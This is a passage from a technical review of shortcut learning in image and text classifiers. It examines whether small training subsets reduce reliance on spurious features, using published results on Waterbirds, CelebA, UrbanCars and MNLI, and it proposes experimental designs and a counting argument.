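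Size alone therefore can't explain why 5,000 images would be too few for one shortcut when 400 are enough for another. The shortcuts, tasks and measures also differ. The CIFAR-100 task requires the network to learn 50 unrelated kinds of object as a single class. Hu and colleagues reported only aligned accuracy, which can stay high while amplification falls.

How strongly a shortcut correlates with the label may matter too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses learning with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network trains, and found that a shortcut was easier to learn when it matched the label more often. If so, inversion that matches the label 70% of the time should be harder to learn from a small sample than a background that matches it 95% of the time.

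A weak correlation doesn't always protect a model, however. Dharmasiri and colleagues also used MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. About 30% of the images conflict with this pattern, so the correlation strength is about 70%, the bottom of the range in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Their results for random subsets were:

| Share of MetaShift training set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
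|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| 40% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 85.4% | 55.4% |

With 5% of the data, or about 114 photographs, average and worst-group accuracy differed by 30 points, twice as much as with 60%. These results have no error ranges, and the worst group may be difficult for reasons other than its background. But they show no sign that shortcut reliance weakens in very small subsets, even at this correlation strength. The networks were pretrained, which may also explain the difference from CIFAR-100.

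### The comparison that would decide

The most useful missing result is accuracy on aligned and conflicting images at each subset size. Hall and colleagues reported these two accuracies over the course of training at a correlation strength of 80%, but not for their experiment on subset size. If very small subsets weaken shortcut learning, the two accuracies should move closer together as the subset shrinks. If a small subset is enough to learn the shortcut, accuracy should stay high on aligned images and fall on conflicting ones.

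A swap test would help separate shortcut use from general error. For CIFAR-100, this means classifying each test image both as it is and inverted, and counting how often inversion moves the prediction towards the label associated with it. Random mistakes would move predictions away from that label as well as towards it. The test should cover correlation strengths from 70% to 95% and use the same number of updates and learning-rate schedule for every subset size. Running it on networks with and without pretraining would show whether pretraining accounts for the disagreement.

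The subsets should also be random, because choosing the examples can change the bias in the data as well as the amount. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) advocate training on carefully selected subsets, mainly to save energy but partly because careful selection can reduce a dataset's bias.

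## The view that a few particular examples matter most

Both views so far treat the examples in a random subset as interchangeable. On a third view, a model learns a shortcut mainly from a few of its carriers, the training examples that contain it, so what the model learns from a subset depends on whether the subset includes those few. Every image in UrbanCars contains both shortcuts, but the main experiments behind the third view use less common ones, in one case present in a single image out of 60,000. In these experiments, all carriers of a shortcut have the same label, so no training example contradicts it.

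### A pattern on one to five images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few randomly chosen training images of one class. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (pictures of clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained networks with the pattern in 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more images, using five random seeds for each number.

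To find out whether a network had linked the pattern to the class, they added the pattern to test images and recorded how the network's output changed:

$$\text{spurious score} = \text{share of test images } x \text{ with } f_c(x + \text{pattern}) - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

Here f_c(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the carriers' class c, and ε is 0.1 for datasets with ten classes. The most conspicuous pattern was random noise over the whole image. With this pattern, the score rose significantly on all three datasets, for both classes tried, when the number of carriers increased from zero to three (0.005% of MNIST).

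A network's score can rise without the network making more mistakes. Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 2% probability of being a zero, and 15% once the pattern is added. The picture counts towards the score, but the network may still classify it as a seven. Yang and colleagues chose to measure probabilities because a single carrier's effect can be too subtle to change any decision. They also measured accuracy on test images with the pattern added. The pattern lowered accuracy even for networks trained without carriers, and accuracy fell further only at around 10 to 100 carriers. So one to three carriers can shift a network's probabilities, but it takes more to change its decisions.

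The number of carriers needed also depends on the pattern. A pattern's average score correlated strongly with how much it changed the pixels (0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). A small patch in the corner was much harder to learn than noise over the whole image. Only simple fully connected networks learned the patch from fewer than 100 carriers. A small convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the larger image networks, including ResNets, did not learn it.

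In a more natural test, Yang and colleagues used photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, water or dim light. They removed one context from the training set, put back a few images of a single class in that context, and trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They then counted how many test images of other classes in that context the network misclassified as the chosen class. Putting back ten images made a significant difference in five of nine trials. With dim light or grass as the context, 100 images made a significant difference in every trial. This is better evidence than the spurious score because it measures changed decisions, although a significant difference can still be small.

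### Hard and easy carriers

Yang and colleagues varied the number of carriers but always picked them at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, kept the number at 100 and varied which images they were. They first trained a small ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 and, after ten epochs, gave each training image a difficulty score:

$$\text{difficulty} = \lVert p - y \rVert_2$$

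Here p is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes, and y is the correct answer, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the 100 easiest or 100 hardest images in one class and trained a new network on the whole dataset. These 100 images are 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. To test the network, they drew the line on every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

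The network misclassified nearly all the test images of the second class when the hardest images carried the line, but almost none when the easiest images did, even when the line was wider. Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with groups of 100 images of increasing difficulty, and the number of errors grew faster than the difficulty did. They measured difficulty before drawing any lines, so the line could not have affected the ranking.

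The difficulty score suggests an explanation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, p − y is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw class scores, so an image's difficulty measures how strongly it pushes the network to change. If the network gives an image's true class a probability of 95% and one other class the remaining 5%, the length of p − y is about 0.07. If those probabilities are 10% and 90%, the length is about 1.27, or 18 times as large. Once the network recognises the object in an easy carrier, it gains little from also using the line, whereas in a hard carrier the line may be the best evidence for the correct label.

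The choice of carriers may also explain why Yang and colleagues got a different result. Their ResNets did not learn a small patch from a few CIFAR-10 images. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 100 carriers chosen at random from a class would include only about two of its 100 hardest images. But the type of pattern could also explain the difference, because a line through the middle of an image is easier to notice than a patch in the corner. No experiment has compared the two patterns on the same images.

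#### Shortcuts learned early and later dropped

The networks with easy carriers learned the line within the first couple of epochs. They misclassified many test images during the first half of training, but few in the second half. With hard carriers, the errors stayed level or increased in the second half. The explanation based on gradients fits this, because early in training the network can't yet recognise the objects, so even the images that later become easy push it towards the line.

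The reason the network then stops using the line is less clear, since no training image contradicts that cue. Mulchandani and Kim write that the network comes to rely more on the object's features, which are more complex but more predictive. The learning-rate schedule may also play a part. They trained for 160 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 80, the start of the second half. They did not report a run with a different schedule.

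Shortcuts do not always fade like this. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the noise pattern, removed all the carriers from the training set and trained for another 70 epochs, but the spurious scores hardly changed. The two results don't contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues used random images rather than easy ones as carriers, a far more conspicuous pattern and a more sensitive measure. But whether a network loses a shortcut apparently depends on more than whether the carriers remain in its training set.

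Many experiments on small subsets also train the model only briefly. A briefly trained model may rely on a shortcut that it would have dropped with more training, and at that stage it also learns the shortcut from easy examples that contain it.

#### The same test with text

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment on MNLI with the word "never". They removed every training pair that contained a negation word, which left 191,504 pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. They then fine-tuned BERT and tested it on entailed and neutral pairs with "never" added.

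| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The 100 hardest pairs, about 0.05% of the training set, were enough to make the model wrong on nearly every pair in its worst group. This is the strongest result for the third view, since the experiment used a real word and a pretrained model, and the model's decisions changed. Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut. The MNLI figures don't quite support that, because the 100 easiest pairs still lowered accuracy by 12 points. Easy examples seem to contribute, but much less than hard ones.

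### Removing carriers

If a model learns the shortcut from a few hard examples that contain it, removing those examples should keep the model from learning it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on CelebA, with gender as the label and eyeglasses as the shortcut. The training set had 2,500 men with eyeglasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without. The model did worst on women with eyeglasses, whom it tended to classify as men.

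Removing the hardest 10% of the 2,500 photographs of men with eyeglasses raised worst-group accuracy substantially. (The paper describes these 250 photographs as 1% of the training set, but by the counts in its appendix they are 2.5%.) Removing the easiest ones instead did not help, even when the easiest 97% were removed. The model trained with the remaining 2,250 photographs therefore relied on the shortcut much less, while the model trained with only 75 relied on it as much as before, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the number of these photographs alone.

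Another possible explanation for this result is that the hardest "men with eyeglasses" include women whom the labelling company marked as men by mistake. Such photographs would directly teach the model that women with eyeglasses are men, so removing them would correct an error in the data rather than weaken a shortcut. Mislabelling can't explain the CIFAR-10 and MNLI experiments in the same way, because the researchers added those shortcuts themselves and no original example of the second class contained them.

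Removing hard examples is useful only if the difficulty score reflects the target feature. In the eyeglasses data, Mulchandani and Kim found that photographs of people wearing eyeglasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. They could therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut by removing the hardest examples of each class, without knowing who wore eyeglasses. On Waterbirds, the background is such a strong cue that images with the usual background are mostly easy, and the hardest images are mainly the bias-conflicting ones. Removing those would take away the examples that teach the model not to rely on the background.

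Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that difficulty scores in general mix the difficulty of the shortcut with that of the target. When they calculated the same score for Waterbirds images with and without their backgrounds, it changed considerably. A common-looking bird on an unusual background can score as harder than an unusual bird on a common one. To separate the two, they train one network to learn the background and a second to learn what the first misses, which gives each image one score for the shortcut and another for the target. Standard training on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training on the full dataset.

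For Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim used background labels to remove the hardest images from only the bias-aligned groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.81% to 90.93%. But the removal also reduced the share of aligned images in the training set, and they made the two classes equal in size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing hard images in particular.

### Subsets of equal size

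The study of coreset selection by Dharmasiri and colleagues, whose results on random subsets supported the first view, also compared subsets of the same size chosen in different ways. Some were group-balanced, with equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and shortcut, as far as the data allowed. Others consisted of the hardest or the easiest examples, by the difficulty score that Mulchandani and Kim used. The table gives worst-group accuracy for subsets with 10% of the data.

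| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.5% | 88.6% | 68.5% | 29.1% |
| UrbanCars, both shortcuts | 8.8% | 64.8% | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| MetaShift | 58.5% | 81.7% | 11.4% | 54.5% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 75.6% | 76.1% | 41.7% | 70.2% |
| MNLI | 58.4% | 63.2% | 7.7% | 45.6% |

On Waterbirds, models trained on about 480 images each, with the same number of updates, had worst-group accuracies ranging from 29.1% to 88.6%. Their average accuracies stayed between 95.1% and 96.7%. Training set size alone does not determine how much a model relies on a shortcut.

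But most of this effect comes from bias-conflicting examples, not from the hard carriers that Mulchandani and Kim describe. A random subset with 240 birds of each class has about 12 waterbirds on land and 12 landbirds on water. The group-balanced subset can include all 56 waterbirds on land and 120 landbirds on water, which lowers the correlation strength from 95% to about 63%. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest images also works better than training on random ones, probably because many of the hardest images are bias-conflicting. The advice to remove hard examples from a dataset with a rare shortcut would therefore be bad here.

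Small subsets of the hardest examples can also fail completely. On MetaShift, training on the hardest tenth gave an average accuracy of 42.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On CivilComments, which also has two labels, it gave 10.0%. The hardest comments are those that an earlier model got most wrong, so they probably include many that are mislabelled or in which the usual cues point to the wrong label. A new model trained only on these comments learns the cues in reverse, so it gets most other comments wrong.

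Dharmasiri and colleagues then separated difficulty from group balance. They kept the number of images from each group the same and chose the hardest, the easiest or random images within each group. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars with the object shortcut, worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when they chose the hardest images. This is consistent with hard aligned images strengthening a shortcut, but it would also happen if the hardest conflicting images were too unusual or too poorly labelled to correct it. Because they changed the aligned and conflicting images together, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

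#### Starting from a balanced subset

In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), Deng, Yang and colleagues proposed a training method that starts with a small balanced subset. They take as many examples from every group as the smallest group contains. For Waterbirds, that is 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 in total. The background does not predict the label in this subset, so the model gains nothing by learning it. After this warm-up, they add the remaining data a few images at a time.

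| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, standard training | 70.0% | 97.1% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Balanced subset, then gradual expansion | 90.3% | 92.4% |

The balanced subset contains less than 5% of the training images. Dharmasiri and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 44.7% with a random subset of about this size. The two research teams trained their models differently, but that probably doesn't explain all of a gap as large as 42 points.

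The expansion stage suggests that order also matters. In synthetic data with a correlation strength of 98%, worst-group accuracy was 93.01% when Deng and colleagues added the remaining examples gradually after the warm-up, but 74.24% when they added them all at once. They attribute the difference to momentum, a running average of past gradients that the optimiser uses for each update. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy quickly fell when they reset the momentum to zero after the warm-up. However, they keep the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, and that version may come from well before all the images are in use. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could train on the full dataset indefinitely without learning the shortcut.

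### What a random tenth leaves of 100 carriers

Suppose 100 images in CIFAR-10 have the line and a researcher draws a random 10% of the dataset. The subset has 5,000 images, and on average 10 of them have the line. About 95% of draws would contain between 5 and 16 such images, and only about one in 38,000 would contain none. If the original 100 were the hardest images in their class, the ones drawn into the subset are too.

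Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mulchandani and Kim tested this case, because they changed the number or choice of carriers rather than drawing random subsets of the whole dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues drew such subsets, but only from datasets with common shortcuts. The case therefore appears to be untested, and there are reasons to expect either result.

If the number of carriers is what matters, the shortcut should become weaker, because 10 images offer fewer examples of the pattern than 100. If their share matters, little should change, because carriers are still 2% of their class. The linear regression model that Yang and colleagues analysed favours the share. For a small share γ of the class carrying the pattern, and without a penalty on large weights, the effect of adding the pattern to a test input simplifies to

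$$\text{change in output} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R/2}{1+\gamma R/2}$$

Here m is the strength of the target feature, σ² is the variance of its noise, and R is the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the pattern's noise. When R is large, the effect rises steeply from γ = 0. With R = 500, a share of 2% produces about 83% of the maximum effect. The maximum is larger when the target feature is noisier, which resembles the finding about hard images. But the formula assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out any effect of the number of carriers, which may well matter when there are only 10.

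Difficulty may also change with the size of the subset. A network trained on 5,000 images recognises the objects less well than one trained on 50,000, so images that were easy in the full dataset may become hard in the subset. Carriers that taught the network almost nothing in the full dataset could then teach it the shortcut in the subset. An experiment could test this by training networks on 5,000 images with 10 carriers, 5,000 with 100, and 50,000 with 10. Each combination would be run once with easy carriers and once with hard ones, using the same number of updates throughout.

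For even rarer shortcuts, chance largely determines whether a small subset includes any examples of the shortcut. A random tenth of a dataset will miss the shortcut 90% of the time if only one example contains it, and 73% of the time if three do. A model trained on a subset with no such examples usually can't learn the shortcut.

When a shortcut is common, a random subset almost always includes hard examples that contain it. A random tenth of UrbanCars, for example, includes about 72 images from the hardest tenth of those in which both shortcuts match the label. This view therefore gives no reason to expect a random subset to be free of the shortcut.

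## What bias-aligned accuracy can and cannot show

A network that uses only the background and a network that uses only the car both classify a photograph of a sedan in an alley as "urban car". Bias-aligned accuracy can't distinguish the two networks, and it is the only measure Hu and colleagues report for their subsets of CelebA and UrbanCars. A high score on those subsets may mean that the model learned the shortcuts, the task, or some of each.

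### Separating the shortcut from the task

Suppose a model answers a share s of all images from the shortcut and the rest from the target feature, with accuracy t. With two labels, t is 50% if the model merely guesses. The shortcut is always right on aligned images and always wrong on conflicting ones, so

$$\text{aligned accuracy} = s + (1-s)\,t, \qquad \text{conflicting accuracy} = (1-s)\,t$$

The difference between them, the bias gap, is exactly s. Aligned accuracy alone gives one equation with two unknowns:

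$$s = \frac{\text{aligned accuracy} - t}{1-t}$$

With a tenth of the training images, bias-aligned accuracy was 80.0% on UrbanCars and 94.0% on CelebA. The table shows the values of s that fit these scores at different task accuracies.

| Task accuracy t | s for UrbanCars | s for CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90% | impossible | 0.40 |
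| 94% | impossible | 0 |

The UrbanCars score is equally consistent with a model that uses the shortcuts for 60% of images and guesses the rest, and with one that ignores the shortcuts and recognises the car 80% of the time. As the training set shrinks from 8,000 images to 800, the highest possible s for UrbanCars falls from 0.85 to 0.60 while the lowest stays at zero, so reliance on the shortcuts could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

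Hu and colleagues do report conflicting accuracy on the full datasets for three ways of training a biased model: standard training; generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that makes the network concentrate on examples it already classifies confidently; and their own method, Echoes, which reduces the weight of examples the network gets wrong. The last column is the bias gap, used as an estimate of s.

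| Dataset | Training | Aligned | Conflicting | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 98.3% | 68.5% | 0.30 |
| CelebA | GCE | 98.1% | 68.4% | 0.30 |
| CelebA | Echoes | 98.4% | 65.5% | 0.33 |
| UrbanCars | Standard | 93.5% | 49.6% | 0.44 |
| UrbanCars | GCE | 91.7% | 49.9% | 0.42 |
| UrbanCars | Echoes | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.47 |

On UrbanCars, standard training gives the highest aligned accuracy, but the Echoes model has the largest gap. Judging by aligned accuracy alone would therefore identify the wrong model as the most biased, although the gaps differ by only a few points, so this ranking is uncertain. On CelebA, the three aligned accuracies differ by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is too close to help rank the models.

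These values of s rest on two strong simplifying assumptions, that conflicting images are no harder than aligned ones except for the misleading shortcut, and that the model uses one feature at a time. Real networks combine evidence from several features. Suppose the evidence from the car varies between images as a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the model is right whenever the total evidence is positive. The background adds 0.5 on aligned images and subtracts 0.5 on conflicting ones. Accuracy is then 93.3% on aligned images and 69.1% on conflicting ones, which gives s = 0.24, even though the background affects the total for every image. The calculation also gives a task accuracy of 91%, when the car alone would give 84%. It is safer to read s as the size of the shortcut's effect on accuracy than as the share of images on which the model uses the shortcut.

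The gap can be negative, which the formula doesn't allow. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the photographs in ImageNet classes by how strongly they contain known shortcuts, such as water in pictures of otters, and compared the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Every model did worse overall when the shortcuts were weak, but in some classes the models did worse when the shortcuts were strong. In these classes, the shortcut was more closely associated with another class, and many of the images were mislabelled or contained several objects. A dataset with two labels and added backgrounds should have fewer of these problems, but a gap still needs checking against the images used to measure it.

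### Which of the two shortcuts?

In UrbanCars, both shortcuts match the label on every aligned image, so a model could score high on these images by learning the background, the extra object or both. The images that Hu and colleagues call conflicting include some on which one shortcut misleads the model while the other still helps it. The pooled accuracy on conflicting images therefore understates the combined effect of the shortcuts.

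For the full datasets, Hu and colleagues report the average accuracy over all groups and a gap for each shortcut. Together with aligned accuracy, these values determine the accuracy of each remaining group, but only approximately, because the published figures are rounded.

| Test images | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match the label | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Only age (CelebA) or object (UrbanCars) conflicts | 94.6% | 76.6% |
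| Only gender (CelebA) or background (UrbanCars) conflicts | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| Both conflict | 46.2% | 20.9% |

Comparing the first row with the last gives s = 0.52 for CelebA and 0.73 for UrbanCars, well above the pooled estimates of 0.30 and 0.44.

In each dataset, one shortcut is much stronger than the other. On CelebA the gender gap is 41.0 points and the age gap is 11.1, while on UrbanCars the background gap is 48.9 points and the object gap is 23.7. A CelebA model loses fewer than four points when only age conflicts, so a model that had learned nothing about age could still have scored about 94% on aligned images. The result for a tenth of CelebA may therefore reflect only the gender shortcut. On UrbanCars, part of the fall to 80.0% may come from the object shortcut, which needed more images than the background shortcut in experiments by Dharmasiri and colleagues. Aligned accuracy can't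 confirm either explanation.

The two shortcuts also interact. A misleading background lowers the UrbanCars model's accuracy by about 42 points when the object matches the label and by about 56 when it doesn't. One would expect this if the network adds up evidence, because a matching object offsets some of the effect of a misleading background.

The full-data figures limit how much task learning could have contributed in the small subsets. Applied to the first and last rows, the formula gives a task accuracy of about 76% for UrbanCars and 96% for CelebA. If task accuracy does not rise when the training set shrinks, a model that ignored the shortcuts could not have reached 80.0% on UrbanCars, and s must be at least 0.16. There is no such lower limit on s for CelebA, because 96% is above the 94.0% that the small subset gave. The task alone could therefore explain the CelebA score, even though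 CelebA seemed to be the better case for small subsets because its aligned accuracy fell least. It would be surprising if a model trained on 800 faces ignored gender when one trained on 8,000 relies on it heavily, but the published subset results don't rule it out.

### How precise the scores are

With 250 aligned test images and a true accuracy of p, the standard error from the choice of test images is

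$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{250}}$$

The resulting 95% intervals are about 74.6% to 84.5% for the smallest UrbanCars subset and 90.3% to 96.3% for the smallest CelebA subset. Aligned accuracy falls by 5.2 points when the UrbanCars subset shrinks from 1,600 to 800 images. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points if the two models make independent errors, and probably somewhat smaller because both models classify the same test images. The fall could still be due to chance.

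Calculating s from aligned accuracy enlarges the error, because the formula divides by 1 − t. If task accuracy t on UrbanCars is 70%, the best estimate of s is 0.33, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.48. This interval assumes that t is known exactly, which it isn't. With 250 aligned images and 250 on which both shortcuts conflict with the label, the difference between the two accuracies would estimate s without requiring t, with a standard error of at most 4.5 points.

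Hu and colleagues' test sets contain 750 images that conflict with at least one shortcut. Hu and colleagues could have measured accuracy on these images at every subset size without training another model.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test images. Another random tenth of the training set, or another random seed, would also change the result. On the full UrbanCars set, worst-group accuracy varied by about 1.5 points across three trials of standard training. Results from small subsets probably vary more, because these subsets contain only a few images that could correct the shortcuts.

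### How far other tests answer the objection

Defenders of the view can point to better tests of reliance, such as the number codes that Utama and colleagues added to MNLI and their split of its natural pairs. The strongest evidence comes from Dharmasiri and colleagues, who found with 400 UrbanCars images that accuracy was at least 88 points higher on aligned images than on the worst group, a larger difference than learning the task would produce.

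There is good evidence that some models trained on small subsets rely on shortcuts. It is less clear that models need less data to learn the shortcut than to learn the task, because none of these experiments measured how task accuracy grows with the number of examples when no shortcut predicts the label.

### Training a network to predict the attribute

Research on a different problem comes closer to a direct comparison. Some methods for removing shortcuts require a label for the background or gender in every training image. Because labelling every image is expensive, researchers label a few and train a network to predict the attribute in the rest. The network's accuracy shows how well it learned to predict the attribute from those few labels.

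Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, took the same number of images from each of the four groups in Waterbirds and in CelebA, with hair colour as the CelebA label and gender as the shortcut. In such a balanced sample the background does not predict the type of bird, so a network has to learn each feature separately. With 32 images per group, or 128 in all, the network identified the background with an average accuracy of 93.1% and gender with 89.4%. As a baseline, they also trained networks on the original tasks with only the labelled images:

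| Training images | Type of bird | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81.0% | 74.2% |
| 64 | 86.1% | 81.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| 256 | not possible | 87.3% |

(Waterbirds has too few waterbirds on land for a balanced sample of 256.)

With 128 images, the attribute networks were ahead of the task networks by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 3.9 on CelebA. With 256 images, the hair-colour network was still two points behind the gender network trained on 128. If these averages are right, reaching 89.4% takes more than twice as many images for hair colour as for gender. This supports the claim that the shortcut takes less data to learn than the task, though the networks learned the tasks quickly too.

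The comparison favours the attribute in two ways. Sohoni and colleagues told the attribute network the correct class of each image, so it only had to choose between the two groups in that class. Without this information, its accuracy on the worst group fell by up to 20 points on some datasets, partly because it then had to recognise the class as well. They also randomly cropped and flipped the attribute network's images, but not the baselines' images. However, both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made the tasks unusually easy to learn.

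A random sample would not have allowed the same comparison, because a network can use hair colour to predict gender as well as gender to predict hair colour. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise gender from 494 labelled CelebA images. Only 4 of the 75 blond people in this sample were men.

| Test images | Gender correct |
|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 88.0% |
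| Men, not blond | 89.7% |
| Blond women | 96.3% |
| Blond men | 68.7% |

The model had apparently learned to use blond hair as a shortcut for "woman". Doubling the number of labelled images raised accuracy on blond men only to 70.4%. Overall accuracy on a random sample would hide this weakness, since blond men are rare. Unless the training images are balanced, the attribute's learning curve is therefore as ambiguous as the task's, because the model may be relying on a correlated feature.

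On Waterbirds, the full method of Nam, Kim and colleagues trained its attribute network with 58 background-labelled images. The final model's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, almost the same as with ten times as many labels. But the attribute network also learned from the unlabelled images, so this result doesn't show that 58 images are enough to learn the background.

Other attributes take much more data to learn. In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) trained a network to sort UTKFace faces into four ethnic groups. They varied the share of the roughly 20,800 training images that had ethnicity labels.

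| Share of images with labels | Accuracy on ethnicity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77.73% |
| 25% | 82.82% |
| 50% | 86.11% |
| 80% | 87.88% |

At 10%, the network had about 2,000 labels, and its error rate was still almost twice as high as at 80%. So not every attribute that could serve as a shortcut is easy to learn from a small sample.

Even so, a model might need less data to learn ethnicity than to learn the task, which in this dataset was to sort people into three age ranges. Standard training on all the images reached only 80.29% accuracy on age, and training on a quarter of the ethnicity labels gave a higher score. But the highest achievable accuracy may be lower for age, because 19-year-olds and 20-year-olds look much alike and belong to different classes. A fair comparison would measure how many images each feature needs to reach, say, 95% of its accuracy with all the data.

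#### Learning an attribute is not the same as using it

A network that can learn the background from 128 labels won't necessarily use it when trained to recognise birds. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar puzzle. Classifiers could decode rich linguistic features from a language model's representations, but tests of the fine-tuned model's behaviour suggested that it did not use them. According to *MultiContrievers* (2024), Lovering and colleagues found that models rely on shortcuts that are very easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that ease of extraction causes this reliance.

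A model can rely less on a bias even as the bias becomes easier to extract from its representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured how easily a linear classifier could extract biases such as negation words and word overlap, and found that methods meant to reduce reliance on a bias made it easier to extract. Measurements of attribute learning therefore complement accuracy on bias-conflicting examples but can't replace it.

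### A better protocol

An experiment on UrbanCars could test the claim by training the same network on three kinds of dataset at each of several sizes, such as 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on up to 8,000 images.

| Training set | What determines the label | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | Background, with car types balanced | How fast the network learns the background |
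| Target only | Car type, with backgrounds balanced | How fast the network learns the task |
| Biased | Car type, with backgrounds matching in 95% of images | Which feature the network relies on |

The extra object should be independent of the label in all three, and a second series should swap the roles of object and background. Every network should receive the same number of updates, and each size needs several random samples and seeds.

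The first two series give the two numbers in the claim, N_s and N_t, the training set sizes at which the network reaches a chosen accuracy on the shortcut and on the task. Publishing the whole curves is better, since the answer may depend on the accuracy chosen. Description length can summarise each curve in one number. As *What they do when in doubt* explains, with only two blocks of data, description length amounts to the loss on new examples at a single training size, so the blocks should be small.

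For the biased series, the researchers should report accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of one percentage point requires 1,600 images per group, more than six times as many as Hu and colleagues had in their aligned group. Swapping the backgrounds would show whether the conflicting images are just harder.

Parts of this design already exist. Marty and colleagues built a test from handwritten digits in which a network decides whether a digit is below or above five. Each image also has a colour and a small watermark in its rightmost column of pixels, and the researchers can separately set how well each feature predicts the label. They vary the number of training images and check which feature the network relies on and how well it performs when the correlations change. For text, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased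 Towards More Extractable Features* measures how hard the target is to extract by comparing examples that all contain the shortcut but differ in whether they contain the target. To measure the same for the shortcut, it compares examples that all lack the target.

Natural datasets need one more group of test examples, because many of their examples contain no biased feature. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls these examples bias-neutral. It counts a feature as biased if the label distribution among examples that contain it differs enough from the distribution in the whole dataset. With a lenient threshold, only 8% of examples in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments, contained a biased feature, compared with every example in the usual benchmarks.

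On a neutral example, such as a sentence pair without a negation word, the shortcut does not predict a label, so accuracy on neutral examples measures how well the model does without it. If the three groups are otherwise equally difficult, the difference between aligned and neutral accuracy measures how much the shortcut helps, and the difference between neutral and conflicting accuracy measures how much it hurts.

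If a shortcut needs less data than the task, the shortcut's curve should rise at smaller training-set sizes than the target's. In the biased series, networks trained on sets with sizes between the points where the two curves rise should have high accuracy on aligned images and low accuracy on conflicting ones. If the two curves rise together and the biased networks still rely on the shortcut, the reason must be something other than the amount of data each feature needs.

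## Why a shortcut can need less data than the task

A model might need fewer examples to learn a shortcut than to learn the task for two reasons. The examples might contain more information about the shortcut, so that any good learner would find it sooner. Or they might contain enough information about both, but the usual way of training neural networks finds the shortcut more easily. In the second case, a different training method could remove the shortcut's advantage without new data.

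### A counting example

To separate the two reasons, suppose each training example has 1,000 inputs, each either on or off. The label is positive when exactly one of two particular inputs is on, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). A third input is the shortcut and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The other 997 are random, and the learner doesn't know which inputs matter.

A learner could find the task by trying every pair of inputs. There are 499,500 pairs, and the label could be positive either when the two inputs differ or when they match, which makes 999,000 candidate rules. A wrong rule fits a random example half the time, so it fits n random examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that any wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 999,000 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1% once n reaches 27.

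To find the shortcut, the learner can count how often each input agrees with the label and pick the highest count. It can't discard an input after one mismatch, because the shortcut itself is wrong 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average in a sample is likely to stray from its true value, gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$2{,}000\; e^{-2n(0.225)^2} \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \gtrsim 120$$

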